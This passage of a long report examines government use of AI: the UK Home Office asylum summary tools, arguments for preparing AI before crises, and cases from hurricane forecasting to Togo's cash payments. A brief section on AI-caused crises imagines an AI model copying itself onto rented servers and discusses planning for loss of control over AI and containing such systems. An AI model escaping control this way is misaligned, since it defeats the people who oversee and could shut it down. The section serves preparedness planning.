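Open Rights Group also questioned whether the tools had made the system faster. Since April 2026, the average number of initial decisions a month has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has been 29% longer. These figures can't show that AI slowed decisions, because staffing, priorities and the mix of cases also affect them, and a saving of 23 minutes would be too small to notice in a wait of weeks or months. But the national figures also don't prove that the tools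 work.

### The legal opinion

In March 2026, Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion it had commissioned from three barristers. The opinion is legal advice, not a judgment, and is more moderate than the group's campaign. The barristers thought that letting AI decide asylum claims would breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a rigorous assessment of whether someone faces torture or inhuman treatment if removed. They saw no such breach in using AI as an aid, provided there were proper safeguards and a person really made the decision.

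The barristers' main worry was that caseworkers might rely on AI summaries instead of reading the sources. A caseworker must consider everything material to a claim, including the interview and the conditions in the claimant's country. If the caseworker relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact, the decision may be unlawful even though a human made it. The barristers wanted clear guidance that caseworkers must read the sources, technical measures to make them open the sources, and an audit trail.

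They also doubted that the tools could save much time if caseworkers did read everything. Illingworth similarly argues that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript, so the summary saves time to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This objection is strong but not quite conclusive, because some pilot users described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who has already read a transcript closely might use the summary to avoid rereading it a week later. The pilot did not separate first readings from later ones, so its results can't show how much of the saving came from reading less of the evidence.

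In the barristers' view, the *Tameside* duty of reasonable inquiry is more demanding when so much is at stake for the claimant. The Home Office would risk breaching it unless it measured both tools' error rates, adequately assessed bias and the tools' effect on decisions, and compared them with alternatives. One alternative would be a tool that indexes the transcript and points to the paragraphs about torture, which would speed up reading without replacing the claimant's words. Another would be to rewrite country notes that are hard to use.

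The opinion's criticism of the quality check is partly mistaken. The barristers thought the Home Office had compared only how often the two groups reached the same outcome, but Calibre records assessors' judgements about the quality of decisions. The better criticism is that the sample was too small and the scores too unreliable to support the conclusion.

The barristers also argued that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and show them the AI's output. A claimant is usually best able to spot what a summary of their interview has left out. The Home Office has declined to tell them, arguing that the summary is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. That reasoning holds only if caseworkers do review the transcript. Ministers have pointed to a monthly check on whether caseworkers considered all the evidence, but this check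 does not cover the summaries.

### Replies from the Home Office and the regulators

The Home Office has answered its critics mainly by saying that people make the decisions. "Asylum decisions are made by trained caseworkers," a spokesperson told WIRED in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), adding that the AI tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information. The barristers had already accepted that people make the decisions. They were asking whether those people could be misled, and describing them as trained caseworkers doesn't answer that question.

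Calling the caseworkers "trained" also overstates what the inspection found. Tuckett found that in 2023 the Home Office had recruited more than 800 caseworkers without testing them for the skills the job needs. In the 2025 survey, 43% of caseworkers were dissatisfied with their training and 44% had received no mentoring. These weaknesses make caseworkers a less dependable safeguard against a bad AI summary. They don't show that the tools are harmful, and a good summary might help an inexperienced caseworker who would otherwise miss something in a long transcript.

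The department has released little that would let others check its claims. It refused to disclose information about the evaluation of the pilots, and the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal in June. Both tools were missing from the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office said their development began before registration became mandatory and that it was completing the records retrospectively. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the department confirmed it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, which tells public bodies how to use AI safely.

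Tuckett's June 2026 report gave the tools only a short paragraph, which called the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". Bot Mutiny reported on 27 October that the inspector had since asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. At that point the inspector had not announced an inspection of the tools, and would not confirm which topics were under consideration before publishing the annual list.

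### The check that did not survive the rollout

The Home Office's 2025 evaluation ended with three recommendations. The department followed them only in part.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Deal with the tools' known limitations before a full rollout | The barristers could find no public information in February 2026 that it had done so |
| Monitor accuracy, quality and use continuously in the early stages, and check for different effects on different kinds of case | Specialists sampled 203 summaries, but testing of the search tool had stopped by August 2026 |
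| Carry out a full evaluation after deployment | The Home Office had promised updated evaluations but had not published them by late October 2026 |

None of the three recommended keeping the pilot's most important safeguard, a specialist's check of every summary before a caseworker saw it. The evaluation mentioned this check only in passing, when it explained the 9%. The pilot's results on time and quality apply to the tool with the check in place, but the Home Office then released the tool without it.

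The reason is probably the time that checking takes. To find out whether a summary has missed something, a specialist has to read the transcript, which took caseworkers without the tool about 72 minutes. Spending anything close to that on every summary would take far more time than the 23 minutes the tool saves. The arrangement that protected claimants in the pilot was therefore never likely to be practical nationwide, and a manager could have worked this out before the pilot began.

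An agency in this position can still screen every output during a pilot, but it should also test the cheaper arrangement it plans to use afterwards. The Home Office could have done this by giving caseworkers unscreened summaries of closed cases, under normal time pressure, and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who had only the transcript. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the department would have to run the same test to learn how many of the remaining mistakes caseworkers catch.

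The Home Office could also add checks that cost less than a specialist. If each sentence of a summary cited the relevant passage in the transcript, a caseworker could verify it in seconds. The citations wouldn't show what the summary had left out, but the claimant could identify omissions. The Home Office already makes the transcript available to claimants or their lawyers, so it could send them the summary too and allow a few days for corrections before the caseworker decides.

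## Why crisis management is given as a reason to prepare AI in advance

Some officials, including many who don't want AI to make decisions, want agencies to develop and rehearse AI tools for emergencies in calmer periods, even if people keep every decision for now. They argue that a crisis brings more decisions than usual and leaves less time for each, and that nobody can build a tool, test it and learn when to trust it while the crisis is under way. A ministry facing a flood or an epidemic may have two days to prepare, while the Home Office had nearly two years between its first asylum pilot and the national release of its summaries and still dropped the check that had protected claimants.

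The conclusion also depends on a third premise, that AI would help an agency make decisions in a crisis, and would help more than anything else the agency could do with the same money and staff. Public bodies that make the argument say much less about this premise than about the first two.

### Public bodies that make the argument

The European Commission's civil protection department held a workshop on AI in June 2025. Its deputy head, Hans Das, opened by stressing urgency, citing climate-related hazards, security threats and tight budgets, according to the European Commission's *Workshop Report* (2025). He said AI already offered powerful tools for preventing and responding to disasters. The national officials who attended were interested, but they said that developers often consulted emergency services only in the final tests, that no dedicated training existed, and that authorities with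 small budgets avoided risky purchases. An agency can't fix any of these problems during a flood, so the complaints support the second premise.

In December, the European Commission (2025) made the case again in a paper for an international initiative on natural hazards. It wanted developers to test language models and AI agents systematically before civil protection agencies adopt them, and planned pilots in real operations from early 2026. It also wrote that AI systems "should never replace human decision making". One of its reasons was that language models produce plausible text even when they have lost information. Such text is most dangerous in a crisis, when events are unusual and readers don't know what to expect.

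Other public bodies also use crises to justify preparing AI in advance, but not to justify full automation. The UK Resilience Academy's *Resilience in the Age of AI* recommends using AI to improve emergency planning while keeping human judgement at the centre. The Commission's research service, the JRC, wants tools tested in a scientific setting first, because mistakes would affect people's lives.

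### What the Commission asked and what the scientists found

The Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which coordinates European help after disasters, asked the Commission's scientific advice service to review the characteristics, opportunities and risks of AI in preparing for and responding to crises, and how the literature suggested reducing the risks. The Centre did not ask how AI compared with other ways of spending the money.

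Eight experts prepared *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) for SAPEA, a consortium of European science academies, in under six months instead of the usual nine to twelve. The report offers principles for choosing tools and does not rate products, partly because performance depends heavily on place. A system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another where the river behaves differently or has fewer sensors.

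The review found that AI does best at standard, data-heavy tasks in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. These provide many past examples to learn from, and forecasts can soon be checked against what happened. AI does worse in new situations, which climate change is making more common. The UCP Knowledge Network's *Do you know how AI can be used in crisis management?* says that wildfires may now occur further north, where a model trained on southern fires has less relevant data. Models can also be overconfident when conditions have changed, which is when officials most need a warning. SAPEA suggests combining AI models with traditional forecasting models, which often cope better with events unlike those on record. It also notes some progress in predicting rare tropical cyclones.

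SAPEA distinguishes an emergency, which happens regularly enough for professionals to prepare, from a crisis, which threatens the basic functioning of a society under deep uncertainty. AI is most dependable in emergencies, where officials also have the most practice. This complicates the argument for preparing AI in advance, which is based in large part on crises, where AI is least dependable and officials have the least practice.

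Some crisis questions don't have an answer that anyone can check. SAPEA describes two ways of ranking communities in Burkina Faso by how vulnerable their people are. One combines indicators according to theory, and the other derives the pattern statistically from the data. With the same data, many communities that ranked among the most vulnerable under the first method ranked among the least vulnerable under the second. An agency deciding where to send food would have to choose between the methods without an outcome to show which was right. Even a precise measurement may not provide the information an agency needs. A satellite image can show how far a flood extends, but not how many people in it lack safe drinking water.

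SAPEA advises against using AI for moral trade-offs, for matters that depend on local knowledge, for unprecedented crises, and for building trust between people. Its doubts about language models are based mostly on general research, because there was little on their use in crises, and the models have improved since. Better models may produce better inferences from related events, but the shortage of data will be harder to overcome because there are no records of an unprecedented crisis to learn from.

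The review also found no evidence on how much human control suits each task in crisis management, and reported that crisis tools do not consistently include a human in the loop or test that arrangement under stress. The assurance that people will make the final decisions is therefore largely untested. This may be the best reason to rehearse, because even when the software is finished, an agency needs to find out what its duty officer does with a recommendation in the middle of the night, with dozens of other messages waiting.

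Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses, such as setting priorities for sending ambulances, but this need not mean that a person approves each decision. SAPEA therefore goes too far in reading the Act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in such uses. Flood warnings and general situation maps mostly fall outside the high-risk list.

### Urgent decisions with distant consequences

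Tina Comes, a decision scientist who chaired SAPEA's working group, has analysed how crisis decisions differ from other difficult ones. In ordinary planning, officials take longer over decisions with further-reaching effects. A city might reroute a bus in an afternoon and spend ten years planning a new district. In a crisis, officials have to make decisions with very distant effects almost as fast as trivial ones. Governments imposed Covid-19 restrictions rapidly, although the restrictions affected education and incomes long afterwards. After a disaster, a city under pressure to rebuild may restore the same layout that made it vulnerable.

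Many such decisions also arrive together. Comes draws on research showing that people under this strain concentrate on local, immediate problems, discount long-term effects, and often fail to correct a biased early decision. Time pressure can even change what people value, making them more inclined to choose an equal outcome over an efficient one. A tool built around preferences that officials stated in calm conditions might then recommend something they no longer want, or it might usefully remind them of what they decided with a clear head, and it cannot distinguish the two cases.

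Some standard advice on designing AI doesn't carry over. Designers often recommend acting in small, reversible steps, but an agency can't evacuate a hospital reversibly. The usual models of automation, including the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, also assume one operator and one machine. In a crisis, firefighters, hospitals, ministries and volunteers all act at once, and their roles change as they go. Comes therefore proposes several principles:

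- Decide in advance which values take priority and what may be sacrificed, for example how much explanation to give up for speed.
- Let the division of work between people and AI change with the situation, but leave officials able to make the moral choices.
- Involve the people most at risk in setting the system's aims.
- Study how people use the system in simulation games, where experiments don't endanger anyone.

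The first principle is worth following even without AI. If hospitals agree before a shortage how they will share ventilators, a clerk could apply the agreement as well as a computer could. An agency can also turn such an agreement into a pre-authorised trigger, a condition people set in advance that, when met, starts an action without a new decision. Some aid programmes already release money when a forecast crosses a set level. Supporters like that these payments are fast and that a politician with a motive to deny a food shortage can't delay them. As Comes notes, this moves power to the people who choose the data and the threshold. However, they have time to debate those choices before a crisis.

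### Human control, inventories and opportunity cost

The Commission's chief scientific advisers responded to the review in a six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). They welcomed the review but wanted several conditions met before AI was widely used. According to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*, they recommended that people remain at the centre of decisions and that staff train with both AI and non-AI tools.

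They also called for an inventory of AI tools that environmental, health and other agencies may already be using. Without one, a government can't know how many of its emergency services depend on the same supplier, or which would fail together if a network went down.

The most demanding recommendation in Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* is to consider the opportunity cost of every use of AI, meaning what the agency gives up by choosing it. The paper also recommends a formal risk assessment that weighs the added value of AI tools against other options. Arguments for preparing AI in advance tend to leave out this comparison.

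The heads of Europe's civil protection agencies discussed the subject in Nicosia on 15 April 2026, in a session scheduled for 90 minutes. The European Commission's background note for the session, *AI for emergency and crisis management* (2026), asked them what their priorities were, what had to be in place before they used AI more widely, which tools they already used, whether public funding was a suitable way to develop new products, and where restraint might be necessary. The meeting papers do not include their answers.

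The Commission attached the advisers' statement, but its questions did not cover whether a non-AI option would work better. It was also commissioning a study of what countries need to scale up AI and of EU-funded tools ready for wider use. That study could contribute to an inventory, but it would not replace the comparison the advisers wanted, because it starts from the premise that scaling up is worthwhile. One of the planned tools, an AI decision-support system within a global wildfire monitoring service, looks like a sensible place to begin. Fires are frequent, so the coordination centre could compare the system's advice with what happened many times before relying on it.

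### Preparing for crises that AI causes

Preparing AI to help with floods is different from preparing a government for an emergency caused by AI. To prepare for an AI model copying itself onto rented servers, for example, the government needs to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally make the cloud company switch the servers off. Most AI tools, including better flood forecasts, wouldn't help with this.

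In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, told leaders to act at once, because advances in AI could make their assumptions about cyber risk outdated within months. Their advice began with getting the basics of security right, although warnings about these crises can sound like a case for adopting AI.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prepare without predicting which crisis will come. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate the symptomless spread that made Covid-19 so hard to contain. Britain's assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

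The method starts with four classes of threat: biological, cyber, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Within each class, planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and write a scenario for every combination, which gives eight per class. This rule is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever currently worries them. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

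Planners then list the capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether it is indispensable. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then choose a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. A "decisive-only" rule requires an effectiveness score of 3.

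Here is a made-up example with eight scenarios.

| | Coordinating ministries | Shutting down an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where it applies | 8 | 3 |
| Effectiveness in those scenarios | 2 | 3 |
| Side effects in those scenarios | 1 | 2 |
| Share that pass the no-regret rule | 100% | 38% |
| Share that pass the decisive-only rule | 0% | 38% |

Coordination helps in every scenario but never ends the crisis by itself, so its rank depends on the ranking rule. Similarly, in the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system in use passed in 32%.

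These numbers are illustrative, since the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. The raters also judged that governments would have to prepare most of the capabilities in advance to use them in time, especially for loss of control and concentration of power. This supports the second premise of the preparation argument, but more for institutions than for software, because officials can assign responsibilities and draft legal powers without any AI. Chatham House similarly recommends setting up emergency back-channels between governments for AI crises, and these channels depend mainly on people knowing whom to contact.

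### Slow adoption now and rushed adoption later

Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, connected the two kinds of preparation in 2025 by arguing that slow adoption of AI in government leads to rushed adoption later. On this view, an agency that avoids AI for years postpones the risk until an emergency, when it has few staff who understand the technology, no tests of its own and no experience of how the tools fail. Pressure to act quickly, perhaps against a threat that AI has accelerated, then leads the agency to buy whatever a vendor can install soonest.

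Parts of this are already visible without a crisis. Some British council staff paste case notes into ChatGPT, and a US agriculture official wants AI agents to make up for lost staff. An emergency would add to both pressures.

Still, the argument is a forecast, and it can be used to justify almost any purchase. Agencies can also rush adoption when there is no emergency, as the Home Office did. The argument best supports learning early, by hiring people who can evaluate AI, putting records in order, and running trials on past cases, which agencies can already do. An agency could do all of this without giving AI any authority over real decisions, and in a crisis it would then be able to reject a bad tool as well as adopt a good one.

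### Too few crises to learn from

The preparation argument assumes that an agency can get a tool ready before a crisis, but rare events provide little training data and even less test data. A national crisis centre that handled two major crises a year and tried a tool in each would have only ten cases after five years. Even if the tool made no serious error in any of them, its true error rate could be up to 26%, by the calculation used earlier for trials. The ten crises would also have little in common, which weakens the result further.

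Supporters can answer that agencies don't have to wait for real crises, because developers can generate artificial images and sensor readings, build physical laws into a model, or run exercises. SAPEA sees value in artificial data but warns that models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on the output of other models. Exercises can only cover crises that their writers have imagined. Neither artificial data nor exercises can supply hundreds of independent examples of a type of crisis that has happened only twice.

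Much of the work in a crisis is ordinary work in unusually large amounts, such as translating messages, sorting calls and matching lists of missing people, so an agency can test a tool on those tasks every week. It can also agree on data formats before a crisis. Comes warns, in DLR's *New EU report* (2025), that AI can't easily connect fragmented data, especially during a crisis.

### Emergencies as a pretext, and powers that stay

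People also accept things in an emergency that they would otherwise refuse. During the pandemic, governments defended increased surveillance as a public health measure, and Comes observes that crises are often used to experiment on people who are in no position to object. Legal limits may also weaken, because the AI Act does not cover systems used for national security, and a government that handles a crisis under that heading could escape its rules. SAPEA calls this a gap that needs careful oversight. Leaders can also declare emergencies for reasons of their own, as South Korea's president did in 2024.

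Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and kept it in place for almost two years. When it ended, a new law made some of its powers permanent. Automation makes this more likely, because the officials who used to do the work move to other jobs.

Defenders of preparation reply that these dangers are a reason to prepare. If a government sets no rules beforehand, ministers will write them during the crisis, when scrutiny is weakest. A parliament with time to think can specify who may activate a system, what it may do, and when its authority ends unless lawmakers renew it. This argument is sound but incomplete, because a prepared system is also easier to switch on, and a determined government can renew a deadline. The hardest limit to evade is a practical one, keeping enough trained people to do the work by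 hand. Kates and Martuscello want emergency managers to keep that ability for a simpler reason, which is that many of the most capable AI systems need a working network.

### What else the money could buy

Keeping those people costs money, and so does AI. The Commission says its research programme has put more than €300 million into AI for disaster management, and its list of further actions relies on existing funds. A regional fire service that spends €200,000 on a prediction tool can't also spend it on two more dispatchers or a radio system that works during a power cut. If the tool would fail in a power cut, the radios may well be the better choice.

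Comes raises another problem with dependence in the UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*. Europe relies heavily on technology developed elsewhere, which could suddenly become unavailable. An agency that builds its plans around such a system also has to pay for a fallback, and the comparison should include that expense.

The reply is that some tools are worth their cost even outside crises. A wildfire model is useful every summer, and a translation tool is useful every day. Countries can also share development costs. If a tool is used regularly, an agency can measure both its benefits and those of extra staff, and compare them. An agency can't do this for a tool meant only for a once-in-a-generation catastrophe, and in that case the dispatchers have a considerable advantage because they can answer calls in the meantime.

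## What simulations and real emergencies show about automated decisions

Because major crises are rare, most evidence about automated decisions in emergencies comes from simulations and from hazards that recur often enough to measure. Some emergency decisions are already fully automated, such as braking a train when an earthquake begins. For others, such as hurricane forecasts, people still make the final decision even though a model is often more accurate.

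### A simulation in which AI outscored people

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with 61 people who had experience of disasters: 30 volunteers, 19 victims and 12 people involved in managing rescue or relief work. The team, led from Cranfield University in England, recruited them mostly through social media and personal contacts. The AI answered correctly 88% of the time and the people 63.3%, a gap of about 25 percentage points. The paper reports this as 39% higher accuracy, which is relative to the people's score.

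Each scenario had five steps:

1. Decide whether a tweet and its photo say anything useful about a disaster.
2. Sort a tweet and photo into one of four categories, such as affected people or damaged infrastructure.
3. Judge whether a tweet and photo show severe damage.
4. Judge whether a satellite image shows major damage.
5. Judge whether a drone image shows a destroyed building.

A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost five. At any step the player could give up one point to ask for a different item.

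The researchers scored answers against the labels in existing collections of disaster images, and they had trained the AI on labels from the same collections. They had also merged some categories to simplify the task, so minor damage counted as "major damage" in the satellite images but as "no damage" in the drone images. The AI could learn that convention from thousands of examples, while the people had only a short tutorial, so some of the answers they got wrong may have been sensible.

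The average also hides weaknesses that would matter in a rescue. The classifiers the AI relied on for its decisions recognised only 51% of the posts about people who were injured, dead, missing or otherwise affected, and 47% of the destroyed buildings in the drone images.

The paper's claim that the AI completed 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios (96%) perfectly is probably a mistake, because the AI's average score was only 1.4 out of 5. If the AI is right 88% of the time at each step, and a mistake ends the scenario, it should complete about 53% of scenarios perfectly and score about 1.1 on average, which is close to the reported score.

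The experiment is reasonable evidence that software can sort disaster images quickly and fairly well, and current models would probably do better than the small ones it used. It is much weaker evidence that software can manage a disaster, because every question had a fixed answer, as in the West Point aircraft test. Nobody had to choose which of two villages to send a boat to, or act on a report that another agency disputed. The researchers also tested the AI on tweets from the same seven 2017 disasters it was trained on, so the result may not hold even for another flood. And because the people worked without AI help, the experiment can't show whether an official advised by the AI would do better than either alone.

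The accuracy such a tool needs depends on how its output is used. In tabletop exercises, emergency managers in Florida were willing to work with information that was only 50% accurate if it arrived within a day, according to Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication on city government. That level of accuracy can be sensible for advice, because a crew sent to look at a street will soon see whether it is blocked, but it would be far too low for a system that ordered demolitions.

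### Actions that start without a new decision

Earthquake warnings leave too little time for a person to consider a computer's advice before acting. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, destructive ones. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves, and a computer estimates the earthquake's size and sends an alert that can arrive before the destructive waves. Trains in Japan and the San Francisco Bay Area brake automatically when they receive an alert. Some California fire stations automatically open their doors so that the fire engines won't be trapped inside if the shaking bends the door frames.

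Suppose a train is 80 km from the source of an earthquake. The destructive waves travel at about 3.5 km a second, so they reach the train in 23 seconds. If detection and transmission take seven seconds, 16 seconds remain for braking. A train travelling at 110 km/h that slows by one metre per second every second will be down to about 52 km/h when the strong shaking starts. A controller who spent ten seconds considering a recommendation would use up most of the braking time.

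A railway can reasonably stop trains on weak evidence of an earthquake, because a false alarm delays passengers by a few minutes, while a missed earthquake could derail a full train. In December 2025, the US warning system issued a false alarm for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada. Repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore alerts on their phones, but a train's automatic brakes would still respond.

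Humanitarian agencies use pre-authorised triggers over days instead of seconds. Bangladesh's Jamuna River flooded badly in July 2020, and a United Nations (UN) scheme paid out before the water peaked:

1. Before the flood season, the agencies agreed on the thresholds, the budget and what each of them would do.
2. In early July, a global river model gave more than a 50% chance of a flood of a size expected about once in five years. The agencies began to prepare.
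3. About a week later, Bangladesh's own five-day forecast showed the river rising more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which was the threshold for action.
4. The UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million. Part of it reached poor households as cash on their mobile phones, roughly $53 each.

If the flood had not come, the fund would have helped families who needed it less and might have had too little left for a later flood. If the trigger had missed the flood, families would have had to sell animals, borrow or skip meals until ordinary aid arrived.

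These two costs determine how likely a flood should be before the scheme acts. Let B be the benefit of acting early when the flood comes, F the cost of acting when it doesn't, and p the probability of a flood. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

p > F / (F + B)

If early cash leaves a household $80 better off in a flood and a false alarm wastes $20, the scheme should pay out whenever the probability of a flood is above 20%. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a false alarm costs as much as a missed flood. That may be true when the fund can pay only once in a season.

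The formula also helps explain why governments let software brake trains but not evacuate cities. An evacuation can kill frail hospital patients, so F is very large, and officials would first have to agree on how to weigh those deaths against the drownings a storm might cause. For the Jamuna trigger, people had made that kind of judgement months earlier, and the forecasts only had to show whether the river met their condition. A trigger that works well is therefore good evidence for the forecast and the threshold, but little evidence about whether AI could choose the threshold.

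### Hurricane forecasts that people still issue

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in June 2025. Every six hours during a storm, its specialists forecast the track and strength up to five days ahead, and later compare each forecast with what happened. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, including those of Google DeepMind's model. The figures below are average track errors in nautical miles.

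| Ocean and lead time | Official forecast | DeepMind model | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

The model's error was 18% lower than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic and 22% lower at five days in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues call its advantage in the Atlantic slight, which seems to understate the three-day figure. However, successive forecasts of one storm tend to share mistakes, so 59 five-day forecasts provide much less evidence than forecasts of 59 separate storms would.

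The model did even better in 2026. Up to 6 September, its track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific were better than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days ahead, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

These records resemble a shadow trial, because the NHC can compare the model's forecasts with its specialists' forecasts and with the storm's actual path. They also show what human review adds, since the specialists can use the model's output when they write their forecasts. The specialists' average track error would often have been lower if they had copied the model's forecasts.

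The forecasters have several reasons for not doing so, mainly consistency. A model's track can swing between runs, and a mayor can't order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it a few hours later. Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for a steadier forecast. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall but jumped around at first. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

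Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, gave another reason in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which Brown said an algorithm does not do. They also judge which models suit a particular storm, which matters because AI models vary so much. Local 10 reports that the European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but forecast strength less accurately than a simple baseline drawn from past storms.

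In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, stresses that forecasters translate the track forecast into hazards, which are what people need to pay attention to. Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October, showed the value of combining models. DeepMind's model identified the landfall area early, while traditional models pointed towards Louisiana, but the NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better. Some meteorologists also dislike relying on a model when they can't tell why it is right.

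Consistency is a good reason to adjust the model's output, but a weaker reason to have a person do it, because software could average successive runs or limit how far the forecast moves each time. The NHC could test that software against its specialists over a season. Cangialosi and colleagues found official forecasts steadier than several leading models in 2023–25, but their comparison did not include DeepMind's model. Explaining hazards to the public is harder to automate, and state and local officials decide whether to evacuate. That decision depends partly on how many false evacuations a town will tolerate, which even a perfect track forecast would not show.

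### Togo's pandemic payments

Togo adopted a machine-learning model during a crisis. When lockdowns stopped many people from working in spring 2020, the government had no register of poor households, and its last census was from 2011. That April it launched Novissi, a cash programme run through mobile phones. In the first phase, it used the voter register to identify and pay about 510,000 informal workers around the capital, Lomé. It then wanted to reach the rural poor, but it had money for only 29% of people in the country's 100 poorest cantons (small districts).

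In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) explain how they helped choose the recipients. They used satellite images to estimate which cantons were poorest. In September 2020, they surveyed 8,915 phone users and matched the answers to records of how each person used their phone. They trained a model to find the patterns that went with poverty, then used it to estimate the living standards of other subscribers. People selected this way began to receive money in November. Officials had set the aims and the budget, but registration, eligibility and payment were digital, so the individual decisions appear to have been fully automated.

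The model missed 53% of the people in the poorest 29%. Picking people at random would have missed about 70%, and the other methods Togo could have used would have missed 59 to 78%. These figures are based on an estimate of poverty, because the phone survey couldn't measure what families consumed. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) notes that the model's accuracy also varied between regions.

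A good register would have worked better than the phone model. In a simulated national programme, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest people, while a well-calibrated formula based on household data missed 37%. Togo had no such data, and many governments with registers rely on ones that are five to eight years old, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*. This supports preparing for a crisis, though the best preparation may be keeping the register up to date. A phone model built in advance also becomes outdated. When the model or phone data was about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14%, which removed most of the model's advantage over choosing by area.

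People also missed out for reasons other than the model. Applicants needed a voter card, a SIM card and enough literacy to register by phone. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of them succeeded, usually after several tries. Even a perfect model could therefore have reached only about 29% of eligible people. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men, and a fairness test that covers only phone users can't detect that gap.

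The programme helped the people it reached, though the effects were small. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* describes a randomised trial of 49,083 people whom the model had selected. One group received monthly payments straight away, and the other received the same total later. The early payments improved food security by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072. Because the model had selected both groups, the trial does not show whether the money went to the right people. The researchers also tried to measure the benefits from phone records alone, but the results were unreliable, even though the model could rank people by poverty.

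By September 2023, Togo had paid $34 million to 920,000 people, and the World Bank had provided $100 million to build on the programme (Cheney, *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives*, 2023). In December 2025, the government launched cash payments for more than 700,000 households nationwide (Togo First, *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households*, 2025). It again sent the money through mobile phones (Togo First, *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide*, 2025), so the payment method remained in use after the emergency, whether or not the model did.

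### How the cases differ

The table adds a crisis of a new kind for comparison.

| Case | Time to decide | Reversibility | Frequency | Feedback | Moral choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking trains | Seconds | The train can restart | Alerts recur, damaging earthquakes are rare | Minutes | Small, settled in advance |
| Flood payments | Days | The money is spent, but does little harm | Every few years on one river | Days for the flood, months for its effects | Settled in advance |
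| Hurricane forecasts | About three hours | A new forecast follows in six hours | Hundreds a year | Within five days | Mostly left to officials who order evacuations |
| Togo's payments | Months | The state can pay missed people later, but not undo the hunger | One programme | Only through surveys | Who should come first |
| A novel crisis | Hours to weeks | Often none | Once | Late and disputed | Large, made under pressure |

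Speed is the strongest reason to automate, but it isn't enough by itself. Trains brake automatically because there is no time to ask anyone and because a mistake does little harm. A government facing an unknown disease may also be short of time, but closing every school harms children, who can't get the lost months back.

Hurricane forecasting has the best feedback of these cases. The NHC issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025 and could score them all on the same scale. This is consistent with SAPEA's finding that AI does best in frequent disasters. But dangerous storms are still rare. In 2026 the Atlantic produced ten named storms and only one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), which left little new evidence on how well forecasts handle Atlantic hurricanes.

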